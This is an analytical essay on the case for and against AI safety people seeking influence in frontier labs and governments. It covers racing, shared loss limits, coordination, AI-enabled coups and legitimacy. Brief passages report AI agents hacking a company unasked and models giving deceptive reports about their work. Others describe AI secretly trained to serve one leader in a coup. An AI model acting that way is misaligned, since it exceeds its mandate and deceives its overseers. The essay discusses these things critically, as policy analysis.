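Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example pulls competitors towards superintelligence as well as better practices, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, a point Amodei accepts.

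The two sides may agree on how entering the race affects risk and disagree only about the size of the effects. In an invented example, a careless company will lead if a careful one stays out, and the chance of catastrophe is then 20 percent. If the careful company enters, everybody hurries. The risk rises to 24 percent if the careless company still wins, but falls to 16 percent if the careful one does. Entering therefore reduces the risk only if the careful company has a better than even chance of winning. If the extra hurry adds one percentage point of risk instead of four, the figures become 21 and 13 percent, and any chance better than one in eight is enough. The calculation also assumes that the entering company really is the more careful one, which the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could all have told themselves about their own companies.

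The objection that seeking influence speeds the race applies mainly to people who found companies, fund them or make their models more capable. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 led to a board seat, but it also funded a laboratory that later started the ChatGPT race. A civil servant or an outside evaluator hardly speeds the race at all. Safety researchers are somewhere in between, because their work can make a product easier to sell and their names improve the company's reputation. This is partly why Bengio asked them to leave.

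### Loss curves and olive branches

Zarkesh also complains that Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, particularly Altman's OpenAI, because it justifies pushing ahead by saying it can't trust others to lead. Zarkesh felt this pressure personally. As competitors came to share Anthropic's worries, it became harder to dismiss the thought that work Zarkesh had been proud of had made the world worse. The pressure is strongest on the most altruistic employees, unlike the pull of company shares.

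Mistrust matters because rivals have to believe each other to slow down together. In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators, common limits on companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

OpenAI's chief scientist made a more specific proposal on 22 November. His paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies usually keep this number secret because competitors could use it to see where they stand. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same material from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156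 a year.

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would make its own promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Separate promises might be easier to defend in an antitrust case than a joint agreement.

Zarkesh called the publication "a true olive branch" but noted that OpenAI might favour this measure because it suits OpenAI. Zarkesh also worried that Anthropic would struggle to trust its competitors, and predicted perfectly reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism. Eight days after the letter, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in return in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures and then set out the drawbacks of this one.

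Anthropic did reciprocate, but there were also objections, some of them good. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. A company that had reached its limit could put all its effort into that stage, and its models would keep getting more capable while their pretraining loss stayed the same. Zarkesh's worry won't be properly tested until a limit would hold Anthropic back and let OpenAI continue.

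A law would require less trust between companies, since it would bind each one whether or not its rivals trusted it. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki said in September that he wanted binding rules for all the companies as well as voluntary steps. People who favour inside influence can fairly point out that only companies at the frontier had these loss curves to publish. Critics can answer that the companies need so much trust now because they spent years racing each other.

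### Two groups and an inspection agency

People who expect a few actors to make the key decisions put their money and careers into influencing those few. That leaves less for the legislatures, courts and inspectors that might have spread power more widely, so the forecast comes true partly because people believed it, even if they all acted sensibly.

In an example with invented numbers, two groups have $100 million each. Each group can spend its money on access to company leaders, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points whatever the other group does. Or it can pay half the cost of a public agency with the power to inspect every company and stop dangerous projects. The agency lowers the risk by 12 points if both groups pay and does nothing if only one does. The table shows the total reduction in risk, in percentage points.

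| | Second group buys access | Second group pays for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| **First group buys access** | 8 | 4 |
| **First group pays for the agency** | 4 | 12 |

Each group has heard that a few people will decide everything, so it thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that the other will help pay for the agency. Paying its own half is then worth 3 points on average (0.25 × 12), while access is worth 4, so both groups buy access. The risk falls by 8 points instead of the 12 it would have fallen if both had paid for the agency. Because the agency never opens, nobody can overrule the company leaders, and both groups conclude that they were right about concentration.

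Paying for the agency is the better choice if a group thinks the chance that the other will pay too is more than one in three. A public promise to pay if the other group pays might be enough, and it costs nothing if the other refuses. Such a deal is much harder to arrange with forty groups and no agreed price.

Employees of rival companies tried something similar in February 2026, when the government was pressing Anthropic to drop its refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter supporting Anthropic (quoted in Reece 2026). They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would yield, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Employees of these companies were better placed than anyone else to remove that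 uncertainty.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp identify a related mistake in how people talk about superintelligence. People guess that it will arrive, then treat its arrival as a fixed constraint on every other policy, when they should treat it as one of the outcomes that policy can promote or avoid. The same mistake is possible with a forecast that a dozen people will control the transition.

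The best reply is that some forecasts are true whatever people do about them. If the takeoff starts in 2027 and the agency needs four years, both groups were right to seek access. The price of chips and data centers also does far more to concentrate AI than any adviser's career choice. People can also pursue more than one approach. While Hendrycks was advising xAI, his center's campaigning arm co-sponsored a 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have regulated every large developer. The charge is strongest when an institution would take two or three years to build and people have that long but are convinced they don't.

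### How many people a coup needs

In the past, people seizing power have needed many others to cooperate, and some of those others have refused. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. Lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after he had announced it.

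In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and programmers, a small group, perhaps even one person, might be able to take over a country. They worry about AI systems that openly obey a single leader, and about systems that someone has secretly trained to serve his own interests while appearing to serve everyone. They also worry that a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems and use them, for example, to plan a campaign or carry out cyberattacks.

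A plot is much more likely to hold together if it needs fewer people. Suppose it fails if any one participant refuses or exposes it, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so. A plot that needs 100 people then has about one chance in 38,000 of holding together, while one that needs five has a 59 percent chance. If the leader picks five especially loyal people, each with only a 2 percent chance of refusing, the plot's chance rises to 90 percent. Real plots can survive a refusal or two, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

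This is a problem for anyone who has spent years earning a place in a leader's inner circle. A leader who wants sole power has no use for an adviser who might object, so the adviser has to appear loyal or lose access. The people who still have access at the decisive moment will tend to be the ones the leader expects to comply. Dismissing the leader may also be hard, as Anthropic's voting structure shows. People in the industry, as well as critics, have considered the idea of one dominant winner. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its competitors need.

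Insiders can also do important work against this danger before it arises. Davidson and colleagues want companies to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, check them for secret loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the same capabilities. They want governments to set rules for legitimate uses of AI and to keep any single national project under the control of more than a few people. An engineer could help build the checks and an official could write the rules, and both tasks are much easier while a leader still has no reason to resist them.

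### Advisers nobody elected

The objection that this influence is illegitimate applies even when the leader has no such ambitions. When an adviser talks a chief executive or a president into a decision that affects everyone, voters don't know the adviser's name and can't remove the adviser.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", though he didn't mean that its members are selfish. They raise large sums, seek posts in governments and companies, favour like-minded people for jobs and grants, and want some research and models kept secret. Outsiders can't inspect their motives and see roughly the same behaviour they would expect from an ambitious clique. Ngo thinks the world has strong defences against groups that accumulate power, so the strategy provokes resistance that could defeat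 it.

Later events fit this fairly well. By most accounts, Collin Burns lost the top job at the American testing center over his ties to Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it, so the distrust now comes from former allies too.

Ngo recommends more work on informing the public and on ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated, since outsiders are less likely to see that work as a grab for power. He also thinks decision-makers' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI, because the evidence will eventually convince competent people. In a fast takeoff, it could convince them too late. But far more of the evidence is public now than when he wrote, which makes his advice easier to follow.

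Müller and Spielkamp report that in 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp compare this to a foundation placing an adviser with a member of the European Parliament who goes on to chair the committee drafting AI law. The case shows that a funder can place staff with a lawmaker who later leads on AI policy, but it doesn't show that Katz changed Heinrich's policies.

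They also object more broadly that a focus on human extinction seems neutral but isn't. Nearly everyone wants to prevent extinction, so the people who study it can present their priorities as common sense, and harms that are harder to quantify get overlooked. They also distrust estimates that turn guesses about unprecedented events into percentages, an objection that applies directly to Forethought's figures for the value of the future in 2027 and 2035. They would rather have decisions about AI made in "parliaments, workplaces, and communities".

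Their view that superintelligence is a distraction looks much weaker after a year in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without being asked to. But their case for democratic control doesn't depend on that view, because who decides what AI does matters even more if AI is about to become extremely powerful.

### Influence that gives power away

Some advisers use their access to persuade the leader to accept limits. They might persuade a company to publish its test results, let outsiders inspect it, or require several people's approval before anyone can change which instructions its most powerful model follows. An official can refuse to carry out an unlawful order. These uses answer much of the charge that such influence is illegitimate, because they let more people see a decision and stop it.

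When Anthropic refused the military in February, it limited what a government could do with its models, as someone worried about coups would want. But the refusal also meant that a private company had put conditions on an elected government. It is easier to defend because it was public, so legislators, courts and voters could judge it. A company that secretly trained its models to disobey the same government would be doing something very close to what Davidson and colleagues fear, however good its reasons.

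The charges that seeking influence speeds the race and concentrates power are strong objections to founding or funding another frontier company to gain influence, building stronger models in exchange for access, and quietly placing allies around a president. They hardly apply to an evaluator who shows that a model's reports about its work are deceptive, a civil servant who drafts a published standard, or a director who gets the company to tell the government when AI starts doing most of the company's research.

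A private conversation in which an adviser talks a chief executive out of a reckless release is harder to judge. It doesn't speed up the race and could prevent a disaster. But nobody outside the company learns that the decision depended on one friendship, and nobody can object if the next conversation ends in a release instead. The adviser can fix much of this by asking the company to write down why it held the model back and to adopt a rule that will apply to the next model.
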